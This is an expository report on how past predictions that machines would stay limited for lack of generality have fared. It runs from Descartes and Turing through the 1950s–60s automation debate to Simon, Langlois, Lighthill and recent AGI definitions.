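# How predictions that machines would stay limited for lack of generality have turned out

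## What does it mean to say that a machine lacks generality?

Since the 1940s, economists, engineers and philosophers have argued that automation would stop short of most human work. They have often reasoned that machines lack generality, the ability to handle many different tasks and unforeseen situations without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. A generality argument is a prediction that machines will not take over some work because it needs generality and they lack it. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check, as are many opposite forecasts that general machines were only a few years away.

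### From organs to instructions

The French philosopher René Descartes made this argument in 1637, about three centuries before the computer. In *A Discourse on Method*, he imagined machines that looked like human bodies and copied human actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests that would still tell them apart from people. The first is speech. A machine might utter words, and even fitting ones if someone touched it in the right spot, such as asking what we want or crying out that it is hurt. But it could never arrange words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, which even the least intelligent people can do. The second test is action. The machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others. Descartes's explanation was that reason is a "universal instrument", of use on every occasion, while the organs of a machine "need a particular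 arrangement for each particular action". On this view, excelling at one task, as a clock does at keeping time, is not evidence of a mind.

Descartes concludes that a fully general machine is impossible in practice. In John Veitch's English version, it is "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough different organs to act in all the occurrences of life as reason lets people act. Robert Stoothoff's translation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, makes the sense of "morally" clearer with "for all practical purposes impossible". The argument is that each action needs its own piece of mechanism, and life calls for so many actions that nobody could fit all the pieces into one body. A way of getting many actions out of one mechanism would answer this argument.

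In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to people who grant that machines can do a good deal but say that no one will ever make one do X. He may have had Descartes in mind, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions archival evidence that he knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote the paper. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, and having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". He observed that people seldom support such statements. He guessed that they see thousands of machines in a lifetime, each with a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and conclude that machines have to be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

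That is a good reply to "never" but a weaker one to "not soon", because next year's machines usually resemble this year's. A worker who wants to know about the next ten years may reasonably judge by the machines already in the shops.

Turing wrote that complaining about a machine's lack of diversity of behaviour is just a way of saying that it has little storage capacity. He measured capacity as the logarithm, to base two, of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000, so it had 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, a number some 50,000 digits long. Until shortly before, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare. This is a good reply to Descartes, because instructions in a store take the place of organs, and engineers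 can keep adding storage.

It does not follow that a big enough store will do any given job. Somebody, or some process of learning, has to fill the store with instructions that produce the right behaviour. Turing himself agreed that no one can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. His example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. One can add a rule to stop, and the rule may cause some new difficulty later. (He denied that this proves people are not machines, since their behaviour might follow natural laws that nobody could write down as rules of conduct.)

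A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory and can swap them for others, so the same computer can run a payroll in the morning and play chess in the afternoon. Turing called such computers universal because, given enough speed and storage, one of them can imitate any machine that moves between definite states. This generality means that nobody needs to design new hardware for each kind of computation, but someone must still write a program for each one, and that program may not be general. A payroll program cannot play chess, and it may go wrong even on the payroll if an employee has two surnames.

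John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, lectured on this gap in 1971 but never published the lecture. In 1986 he wrote an essay to replace it, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he argued that AI programs had obviously lacked generality in 1958 and still did. He wrote that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced a complete rewrite, and that no one knew how to make a database of common sense that any program could use. The computers running these programs were already as universal as Turing had described, so predictions about generality concern what a machine can do with the program it has, without a new one for every job.

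### Flexibility, common sense and versatility

People who say that machines lack generality may mean that they lack flexibility, common sense or versatility. A supermarket cashier has all three. Flexibility is the ability to cope with a situation nobody planned for, as when the card reader fails with a queue waiting and the cashier finds a way to carry on. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people use without stating it. The cashier uses it to put eggs on top of tins and to recognise that a lettuce priced at £90 is a mistake. Early critics of AI, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, complained mainly that machines lacked common sense. Versatility is range across different tasks, and the cashier can also mop up a spill, restock a shelf and explain a refund. Engineers call a machine brittle if it works well on expected cases but fails badly on slightly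 unusual ones. A brittle machine lacks flexibility, often because it lacks common sense.

Recent attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across most mental tasks, consider performance as well as versatility. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set level of performance, so how general a machine is depends on the level chosen. In response to a claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could discuss almost anything, they argued that a model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough.

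In practice, too, a model can have some of these abilities and lack others. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted tests of human intelligence for AI models. Their common-sense questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A separate group of tests covers "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve new problems that learned habits will not solve, which is close to flexibility. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got full marks for common sense and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5, from 2025, got seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning and full marks for mathematics, but still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since overtaken both. Someone who predicted in 2020 that machines would "lack generality" in 2023 would have been right or wrong about GPT-4 depending on which ability they meant.

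### Four premises

Suppose someone had predicted, before self-service tills existed, that cashiers would be safe from machines for twenty years, because the job needs a person who can recognise anything that comes along the belt. This reasoning holds only if four things are true.

1. Machines lack the ability now.
2. The task needs the ability.
3. The lack, if there is one, will last for the whole period.
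4. Nobody will reorganise the work so that a machine without the ability can do it.

Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a laboratory may already have a camera that recognises groceries from any angle, and the forecaster may not have heard about it.

Even if no one ever builds a camera that can recognise any object, a machine may still be able to identify produce at a shop counter, because that job never required such a camera. A small shop might sell forty kinds of loose fruit and vegetables, and a device that measured colour and shape might tell those forty apart while recognising nothing else. The shop would not have to change its counter or its goods. It is easy to overestimate what a task requires, because people bring general abilities to everything they do and naturally assume the task needs them.

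Or the forecaster is right about the job and right about the machines of the day, and the camera arrives in year eight.

Supermarkets mostly took the remaining route and changed the work. Manufacturers printed a barcode on every packet, so a scanner could price a tin of beans without being able to recognize one. Later the shops got customers to do the scanning. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, described the general choice in 1960 as adapting the organism to its environment or the environment to the organism. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the passage and illustrates it with the crossing of North America. Explorers relied on their legs, which can handle almost any ground. Railway companies laid track, which let locomotives that could not have crossed a ditch without it travel faster than the explorers.

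Langlois also gives examples from factories. In Adam Smith's day, a pin-maker working in a team produced almost 5,000 pins a day. By 1980, one person minding 24 machines produced about 6 million a day, and the machines could only make pins. But reorganising work seldom removes people altogether. It tends to leave unexpected problems to someone whose job is to handle them, like the assistant at the self-service tills. Whether a forecast about cashiers came true can therefore depend on whether that assistant counts as a cashier.

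The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is weaker than it sounds. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. That is how much support the argument gives its conclusion, but the conclusion may be more likely than that, because cashiers could keep their jobs for reasons unrelated to generality.

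### Capability and deployment

Many of those other reasons separate capability, which is what a machine can do in a fair trial, from deployment, which is how far people use it for the work. Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to rest on capability alone, because deployment also depends on law, ethics and social acceptance. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise caution that their score does not directly predict automation.

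Cost can keep people in a job that machines do better. In another passage that Langlois quotes, Simon imagined computers a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. He expected firms to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster than both. Simon wrote that predicting we can build such machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". The barcode is the opposite case, in which machines were put to use before they had the ability that people had thought necessary.

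"No machine will recognise groceries" and "cashiers will keep their jobs" are different predictions, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other. Someone who switches between them can claim to have been right almost whatever happens.

### Scoring a prediction

A prediction can be scored only if it specifies a task, a standard of success and a date. Turing supplied all three in 1950. The task was his imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years the average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest built on the game, still fell far short of this by 2000. Morris and colleagues note that language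 models have since passed some versions of the test, but this happened later than Turing predicted, so his forecast failed.

Even this standard is open to dispute. In 1991 a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges in a contest, which on a loose reading of Turing's prediction would have proved him right nine years early. But the trial was very small and gave no strong reason to think that average questioners would be fooled as often over many rounds.

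On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. Marcus had a point, because definitions of AGI differ in whom they compare machines with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, while Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question. Employers mostly hire specialists, as Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?*, so whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on which comparison is used.

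This report uses four verdicts to judge the predictions, whichever side made them. The verdicts, like the four premises, were devised for this report.

- Held: the prediction was true up to its date, or has been true so far if the date is still to come.
- Held for a time: the author gave no date, and the prediction stayed true for years and then stopped being true.
- Failed: events broke the prediction within its stated period. "Never" counts as a period without an end.
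- Too vague to score: two fair-minded readers could look at the same events and disagree about whether it came true.

The rule for undated claims is a compromise. Strictly, a claim without a date cannot be scored, but many reassurances take the form "machines cannot do this, so the job is safe", and excluding them all would leave a small and unrepresentative record. Where a forecaster also gave a probability, one can check calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. This can be done, for example, with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes.

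A prediction can also hold for a reason other than the one its author gave. Descartes predicted that no machine would cope with all the occurrences of life as a person does, and so far he has been right. But his reason was that a machine needs a separate organ for each action, which stopped being true once machines could store their instructions. He also said that machines would "never" give fitting answers to whatever was said to them. It took more than three and a half centuries to prove him wrong, but machines can now answer almost anything fittingly.

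## What did the postwar automation debate expect machines to leave to people?

In 1955 the word "automation" was too new to be in standard dictionaries. That October a subcommittee of the US Congress spent nine days asking company presidents, union leaders and scientists how automation would affect employment. *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), which gives the subcommittee's conclusions, lists workers whom its members expected automation to affect little. Over the next ten years some writers predicted mass unemployment, and others replied that very little was changing. Most of these forecasts were about jobs, but forecasters often based them on what machines could or could not do.

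### Why automatic machines needed long runs

One witness defined automation as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". The typical example was the transfer machine, a long row of workstations with tools set up for a single product. At the first station the machine might clamp a rough engine block and drill it. A mechanical arm then moved the block to the next station, which bored the cylinders, and so on down the line. Walter Reuther, head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, told the hearings about an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117, according to Time's *Automation*.

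The subcommittee thought the essential element was feedback, in which a sensor measures what the machine has done and the machine corrects itself. If a cutting tool wears down and the parts come out slightly too thick, the sensor detects the error and the machine moves the tool closer. This flexibility is limited. The machine can adjust for a worn tool because its designers knew that tools wear, but it would be no use if someone sent a different engine down the line.

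The debate also covered computers, though they had little to do with production in the 1950s. ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, weighed 30 tons and could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, according to a history of the debate in The American Interest. Businesses started processing data by computer in 1951. Fifteen years later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) that the most extensive uses were still routine ones such as accounting, billing and stock control, along with scientific and engineering calculations.

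A transfer machine was worth building only for a product that would sell in large numbers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a machinist can make a part for $11, while a transfer machine costs $100,000 to build and then makes each part for $1. At 10,000 parts, both methods cost $110,000. If the company changes the design after 5,000, it has spent $105,000 on parts the machinist would have made for $55,000, and much of the machine is scrap.

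Oil refineries and chemical plants did not have this difficulty, because their product flows through pipes, so nobody has to pick it up, and one hour's output is much like the next. Instruments could measure temperature, pressure and flow continuously while motors opened and closed the valves. The subcommittee heard that automatic handling in chemical plants had already gone about as far as it could with existing products and processes.

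Other manufacturers had to make their work more like a refinery's. John Diebold, a consultant who testified in 1955, had argued in his book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952) that a company had to redesign its processes, and sometimes its products, around automation rather than just add a few new machines to an old factory. The subcommittee similarly advised small plants to study product design and standardisation so that they could get longer production runs. A company that narrowed the task in this way did not need a more general machine.

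Witnesses also told the subcommittee that small firms might turn their "comparative adaptability and flexibility" into a strength and take the business that mass producers left behind. This argument applies the idea of generality to firms, and it assumes there will always be short runs and odd jobs that automatic machines can't do cheaply. But the same finding included testimony that smaller and less expensive automatic machines would "in due course" become available. That prediction came true and weakened the first one, because a small firm's flexibility stops protecting its workers once the firm can buy a flexible machine.

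### The workers whom automation would not reach

The subcommittee's seventh finding was that large numbers of people in the professions and services "will not be significantly affected by added automation, however it may be defined". The members expected this to be largely true of trade, finance, entertainment and government as well, and gave purchasing agents, shipping clerks, salesmen, actors and bus drivers as examples.

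The members were predicting how far employers would use automation in this work, and they left open what machines might one day be able to do. Their finding begins by granting that the degree of automation science made possible might "surpass the limits of present imagination". They gave no reason for their prediction. A reader might supply one, for example that a bus driver has to deal with traffic and a salesman with people, but the finding doesn't claim that machines lacked generality. The members also gave no date, although elsewhere in the report they advised policymakers to look three to five years ahead or longer.

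Some of their own evidence conflicted with this view. They had studied data processing and office work as one of their six cases, and they mentioned bank paperwork as another area where technology was advancing quickly. They expected computers to handle airline reservations and urged government departments to automate. They also learned of several cases of layoffs during the hearings.

By the mid-1960s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, six sectors had most of the country's computers: the federal government, insurance, banking, aerospace, electrical machinery and cars. The first three belong to finance and government, where the subcommittee had expected automation to make little difference. Its forecast for those two fields held only briefly.

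Most of the people working there kept their jobs, however. In *The Bogey of Automation* (The New York Review of Books, 26 August 1965), the sociologist Daniel Bell reported a Civil Service Commission survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees. It found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, or about one in 800. Of those displaced, 77 per cent moved to other work at the same level and no more than 2 per cent, about 33 people, lost their jobs. Bell reasonably attributed this to the government's rapid growth, which makes the figures a poor guide to what happens in a shrinking industry. They also leave out anyone the government would have hired if it had not bought computers.

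The forecast about the five named occupations could mean that the jobs would survive or that the work would hardly change. The two readings turned out differently, so most of the occupations need a separate verdict on each.

- Purchasing agents and buyers in the United States number in the hundreds of thousands, more than in 1955. Software now compares suppliers' prices and reorders stock automatically. The forecast held for the jobs, and for the work it held for a time.
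- Shipping clerks also number in the hundreds of thousands. Barcodes and stock-control programs have taken over much of the counting and form-filling that a clerk did in 1955, so the verdicts are the same.
- Sales workers number in the millions, and the forecast held for their jobs taken as a whole. But "salesmen" included everyone from car dealers to people selling brushes door to door, and customers now place many of their orders on websites. For the work, the forecast held for a time.
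- Actors number in the tens of thousands. Film and television had already let one performance reach millions of people before 1955, and producers still hire people to play the parts. The forecast has held.
- Bus drivers number in the hundreds of thousands, and most of them drive school buses. Driverless cars carry paying passengers in some cities, but nearly every bus still has a driver. The forecast has held.

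Total American employment has more than doubled since 1955, so an occupation can have grown while its share of the workforce shrank.

The subcommittee's introduction also mentions the electronically controlled elevators in new skyscrapers, but not the people who operated the old ones. The economist James Bessen later traced the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and judged that only elevator operator had disappeared mainly because of automation. Few other jobs need so little general ability, since an elevator stops at known points in a closed shaft and passengers can press the buttons themselves.

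Bessen's finding is good evidence against the idea that machines were about to abolish whole occupations. It is weaker evidence that workers were safe, because an occupation can lose nearly all its members and still count as surviving, as happened to telephone operators because of automatic switching.

The members behind the 1955 report were also impressed by the "countless local television repairmen" who owed their living to the mass production of television sets, and they expected service jobs like these to make up for jobs lost in factories. A repairman had to find an unknown fault in somebody's living room, which took as much flexibility as any job on the list of safe occupations. Although no machine took over the work, the trade later shrank to almost nothing because television sets became more reliable and then so cheap that people replaced them instead of having them repaired.

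### Forecasts of mass unemployment

The best-known early warning came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had helped develop the theory of feedback. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared the automatic machine to slave labour and reasoned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the economic conditions of slaves. He predicted unemployment beside which "the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". He added that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar work.

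Reuther told the 1955 hearings that electronic controls would one day run "entire plants, offices or departments" in much of industry and commerce. In the same period, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines now threatened the skills of office workers in particular, including sorting, filing, checking, calculating and remembering. He also thought that human labour itself was gradually becoming redundant.

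In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists, sent an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. They argued that cybernation gave industry almost unlimited capacity to produce while leaving more and more people with no place in the labour force, and that the country therefore needed to give everyone an income, whether or not they worked. As evidence, they cited productivity growth of more than 3.5 per cent a year for three years running and unemployment that had stayed high since the recession of 1958. They told the president to expect productivity to grow even faster.

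The economist Ben Seligman, who shared their alarm, explained in Commentary's *Automation and the State* why growth might not help. He pointed out that the economy had grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled, who needed them most. Machines were displacing workers in mature industries such as cars, steel and clothing, and he doubted that those industries could sell enough extra goods to rehire them.

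Some replies were as sweeping as the warnings. An article that FEE, a free-market foundation, published called the fears "just plain silly". The writer declared that factories without workers did not exist and never would, "either in my time or yours". Some factories now run unattended for days, but they still employ people to maintain the machines and plan the work. Whether these count as factories without workers is debatable, so the prediction is too vague to score.

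### The case against alarm

Bell opened his essay with the saying "For example is no proof". He thought that people on the other side argued from striking cases, such as a single new machine, when they should have been looking at the whole economy. Reuther's engine-block line needed 65 per cent fewer workers than before. But according to union economists whom Bell cites, the car industry as a whole made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with only 17 per cent fewer workers.

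His main evidence was productivity, or output per hour worked. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, each worker would be producing much more than before. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by about 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by about 3 per cent a year since the war. Much of the increase came from farming, where productivity grew by 5.7 per cent a year between 1947 and 1959 as surplus workers left for the factories. In manufacturing, where the automatic machines were, it grew by only 2.5 per cent a year.

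Bell blamed unemployment on slow growth. When productivity rises, the country can make the same goods with fewer workers, so output has to grow just to keep everyone employed, and faster still if the labour force is growing too. In 1965 the economy needed to expand by about 4.5 per cent a year to stop unemployment from rising, and it had managed that in only three of the previous eight years. Bell answered people like Seligman with the economist Robert Solow's finding that unemployment had not become more uneven between regions during the 1950s, or between skilled and unskilled occupations, as it should have if machines were making the unskilled unemployable.

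Bell relied on two sources for the state of the technology. Charles Silberman had written in *Fortune* that January that, ten years after computers came into use, "no fully automated process exists for any major industry in the U ...", and that there was no prospect of one soon. The other source was a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which together accounted for almost half of civilian employment. As Bell reported it, the study found no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of them over the next ten years, and six more would use computers only in their offices. Computers might control production in the remaining 14, but eight of these, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised, which left only six where automatic production would be new.

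Donald Michael, a social scientist whose predictions Bell had attacked, disputed this account in The New York Review of Books that November. After asking about the study, he doubted that it was designed to measure the effects of automation. He added that no honest study could rule out computers in an industry for ten years. Bell replied in the same publication and restated the finding in weaker terms, writing that the study contained "no reference" to computers as likely to be of use in the 16 industries.

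That claim is considerably weaker. Researchers may not have mentioned computers in a chapter on shoemaking because they had considered them and ruled them out, or because they had more pressing things to write about. The American Interest has since made the claim stronger again, saying the survey found that no automation of any kind was likely in the 16 industries in the next decade.

The Labor Department published an enlarged version of the study in February 1966, six months after Bell's essay. In it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that computers were in use "in all branches of industry, business, and government", with about 25,000 installed by the middle of 1965. It also found that firms were gradually extending their use to work closer to production. Bell's forecast about the 16 industries, as he first worded it, therefore failed. He also concluded more broadly that a manufacturing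 economy run by computers, with only a handful of workers, was still science fiction, which was true in 1965 and for decades afterwards.

Michael was more convincing about how long change takes. He wrote that it had taken ten years to learn how to fit computers to industrial and business practice, and that few users were yet getting the most out of them. He also argued that national averages would hide the early effects, quoting the Secretary of Labor's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is, on average, comfortable. This is a fair objection to using productivity figures to predict the future, but it does not support the claim that a revolution had already arrived.

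Michael himself predicted that cybernation would "disrupt the whole labor market, from executives to menials" within ten to twenty years. Unlike most of these predictions, his has a date. But he explained in his letter that he chose "disrupt" to include big changes in what people did at work as well as the loss of jobs. Almost any twenty-year period would fit some reading of that, so the forecast is too vague to score. Bell's dated forecasts have a similar problem. He expected that no technology still unknown in 1965 would be important before 1985. The microprocessor appeared in 1971 and was inside millions of personal computers by 1985, but whether it was important to the economy by then depends on the measure.

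The events of the next few years supported Bell's view. Unemployment fell to 3.4 per cent as government spending rose with the war in Vietnam. The war also took young men out of the labour market, which makes the evidence less clear. Still, if machines had made millions of people unemployable, they should not have found work when spending rose. In its 1966 report, Johnson's commission on automation, which included Bell, had already written "We dissent from this view" about the idea that the country was on the edge of an economic transformation.

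The Triple Revolution committee's forecasts of mass unemployment and ever-faster productivity growth both failed. Wiener's unemployment forecast failed too. In 1950 he roughly estimated that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established, but unemployment in 1970 was far below its 1930s level. American industry lost many jobs to automation after the recession of 1973–74, when the public debate was already over. These losses were serious for the people affected but far smaller than Wiener had predicted.

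Wiener and Heilbroner were much more accurate about machines than about jobs. Computers did take over filing, checking and calculating, and white-collar work has not been exempt. The subcommittee was roughly right that the people on its list would keep their jobs, but it underestimated how much machines would change what many of them did. Herbert Simon, the economist who expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years, separated the two questions more clearly than most others in the debate, calling himself a technological radical and an economic conservative.

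### Changing the tape instead of the machine

During this debate, engineers were removing the need for long production runs. In 1952, MIT demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine, which cut metal with a rotating tool guided by a list of numbers. Until then, a machinist had guided the tool by turning handles, or a factory had built a special machine for each part.

1. A planner works from the drawing and writes down the positions that the tool has to pass through, along with its speed.
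2. Someone punches these numbers as holes in a tape.
3. The machine reads the tape, and motors move the tool or the table to each position in turn.
4. Sensors report the actual position, and the motors correct any error. This is the same feedback principle that the subcommittee had described.
5. To make a different part, the operator changes the tape, and usually the clamps and cutters as well.

The idea is close to Turing's reply to Descartes, with instructions taking the place of special machinery. Extending the earlier example shows its effect on costs. If preparing a tape costs $500 and the machine then makes each part for $6, including a share of its purchase price, a run of n parts costs 500 + 6n dollars. This is cheaper than the machinist, at $11 a part, on any run of more than 100 parts. The transfer machine becomes cheaper still only above 19,900. A great deal of work that had been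 too varied for automatic machines fell between those two numbers, and much of it was the kind that small firms were supposed to live on.

Later machines such as the Milwaukee-Matic, famous by 1963, could also change their own cutting tools, so they could drill, bore and mill a part in one setup. Each of these machines still needed a person to write the instructions for every new part. It was versatile within metal cutting, but no better than a transfer machine at dealing with something nobody had planned for.

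The Unimate, the first industrial robot, applied the same idea to handling objects. A worker led its heavy mechanical arm through a job one position at a time. The machine stored the positions in memory and repeated them until someone led it through another job. In 1961 General Motors installed one at a factory near Trenton, New Jersey, where it picked red-hot door handles off a line and dropped them into cooling liquid, a task the workers were glad to be rid of.

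Neither invention spread quickly. Numerically controlled machines still made up a small minority of machine tools in American workshops in the early 1980s. The Unimate poured a beer for Johnny Carson on *The Tonight Show*, but labour was plentiful in the 1960s and manufacturers did not want to pay for a costly, unproven machine. The American robot industry faded and Japan took the lead, as The American Interest recounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in 1966 that the first buyers of a new machine usually need to expect large savings over their existing equipment, and that most of an industry follows only after those buyers have made money from it. A 1955 prediction that short runs would stay with skilled machinists for another twenty years would have been mostly right, even though the machine that could do the work already existed.

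The Unimate's first job was also a poor test of its versatility. It did the same thing with the same part all day, as a purpose-built machine could have done. It could not see, so it depended on each door handle arriving in the same place and would have missed one that had slipped a few inches along the line.

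## Did machines replace thinking before they replaced eyes, hands and legs?

Herbert Simon's 1960 paper "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" looked ahead to 1985. Simon wrote that machines had already replaced people as a source of power and had taken over many simple, repetitive tasks of eye and hand. People, he thought, still had the advantage in solving varied problems, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground to wherever they were needed.

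Simon expected people to lose the advantage in problem solving first. In a passage that Langlois quotes, he wrote that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was not far off, and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". He thought replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" was much further away. He also forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to replace people in every function of an organisation. Organisations employ cleaners and repairmen as well as managers, so the forecasts are consistent only if he expected machines to think by about 1970 and do manual work by 1985 at the latest.

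The forecast about thinking failed. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in the early 1970s the best programs still played like good club members. No program of that time could hold an ordinary conversation. Even in 2002, Langlois wrote that whether machines had duplicated human thinking yet depended on what one counts as duplicating. AI models now write software, prove new theorems and discuss almost any subject, but they arrived about half a century after Simon's date.

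### Why people can keep work that machines do better

Simon did not expect such machines to put everyone out of work, because of comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In his example, a computer is a thousand times faster than people at bookkeeping but only a hundred times faster at dictation. Suppose a person can do one ledger or one letter in an hour, and a firm has 100 hours of staff time and one hour on the computer.

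- If the computer takes dictation and the staff keep the books, the firm gets 100 letters and 100 ledgers.
- If the computer keeps the books and the staff take dictation, the firm gets 100 letters and 1,000 ledgers.

The second arrangement is better, even though the computer is faster at both jobs. The firm gives up ten ledgers for each letter the computer handles, but only one for each letter a person handles.

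Comparative advantage can keep people employed because computer time is scarce. In a made-up example, a computer rents for $500 an hour, and a bookkeeper and a stenographer each earn $2 an hour. The computer can do the bookkeeper's hour of work for 50 cents and the stenographer's for $5, so the firm replaces the bookkeeper and keeps the stenographer. If the rent falls to $100, the computer can do the stenographer's hour of work for $1, and the stenographer can compete only by accepting half the pay. People may therefore still have work when machines are better at everything, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

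In practice, bookkeeping jobs survived better than stenography jobs. The United States still has more than a million bookkeeping clerks but few stenographers outside courtrooms, because managers got dictation machines and later typed their own letters on word processors. Simon offered his figures only as an illustration, so this does not make him a bad forecaster, but it shows that a firm can abolish a job by reorganising the work, whatever the relative speeds of people and machines.

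Simon's actual forecast for 1985 was that more people would maintain machines, design products and organisations, or provide personal services, and that companies would need less ordinary supervision. In another passage from 1960, he added jobs in "relatively rough" surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 review of early AI forecasts). Langlois judged that the predictions in the 1960 paper "hold up remarkably well", and pointed to the growth of the service economy.

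Langlois was right about the jobs. But Simon expected comparative advantage to keep people in them even when machines could do them too. His forecast held mostly because machines still couldn't do those jobs. In 1985, no machine could have repaired a boiler or waited at table.

### Changing the machine or changing the ground

Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more flexible, as the railway companies did by laying track. The machine then depends on those surroundings. A locomotive cannot handle any variation that remains, such as a tree across the line.

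Assembly lines have the same weakness. If a line needs square pegs and a round one turns up, the whole line may stop, and a faster line loses more output while someone clears it. Companies therefore surround the machinery with people who deal with surprises, from maintenance workers to senior managers, whom Langlois calls buffers. They turn a messy situation into something the system can use, as a professor does when she reads an essay and sends the registrar a letter grade.

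Some kinds of variety are easy to mechanise. Langlois separates variation within a known set, such as square, round and triangular pegs, from variation that nobody listed in advance, such as his example of a whale coming down the line. Around 2000, the computer maker Dell let customers choose from a long menu of processors and drives. Its production system handled these choices automatically but could not supply anything missing from the menu.

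A machine can also take on several jobs without becoming more flexible. In the Swedish town of Jönköping, cottagers once made matches by dividing the work, with some cutting the wood, others gluing boxes and others coating the tips with chemicals. In 1870 the town's match factory hired an inventor, Alexander Lagerman, whose machines combined many of these jobs. They often did the work quite differently, so Lagerman did not need to copy what each cottager's hands did. One machine now did the work of several trades, but it could still only make matches.

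### Would economics keep machines specialised?

Langlois predicted from this history that machines would remain "idiots-savants", brilliant at one thing and useless at others, even if AI researchers overcame the technical obstacles to general machines. He argued that simplifying a machine's surroundings is almost always cheaper than building a machine that can handle them as they are. He thought nobody should want Dell's system, for example, to make the small talk about grandchildren that it lacked.

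Today's chatbots can ask about your grandchildren, and the same general-purpose model can draft letters, write code and explain tax forms. Such a model can be cheaper than specialised programs because its developer spreads one large development cost over many uses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to develop and $100,000 to adapt to each new task, while a specialised program costs $2 million per task. The general model saves $1.9 million on each task and becomes cheaper overall after about 530 tasks.

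Langlois's argument works best if engineers have to build each ability separately. Language model developers avoided this by training a model on a vast amount of text, which gives it thousands of abilities at once.

Langlois's reasoning still applies to tasks repeated often enough. If a specialised program costs one cent less each time it runs, it earns back the extra $1.9 million after 190 million runs. A bank that processes billions of card payments should probably use a narrow program, even if a general model wrote it. His prediction held for a time for desk work that comes in small and varied quantities. It has lasted longer for machines that handle objects, partly because a company can copy a robot's software almost for free but must pay for the motors and joints of every robot it builds.

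### The general-purpose robot as a mirage

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, was skeptical of general-purpose robots for technical reasons. The head of Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, wanted an outsider's opinion of AI, so Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting people in the field. He then wrote his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), and the council published it in 1973.

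Lighthill approved of research into automating particular tasks and into computer models of the brain. He objected to the work in between, which he called "Building Robots" and which included programs meant to solve problems in general. He found that programs had done well only when their programmers supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem.

He blamed the failure of general methods mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a robot can choose among 20 actions at each step, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible ten-step plans. A computer 20 times faster can search only one step further in the same time.

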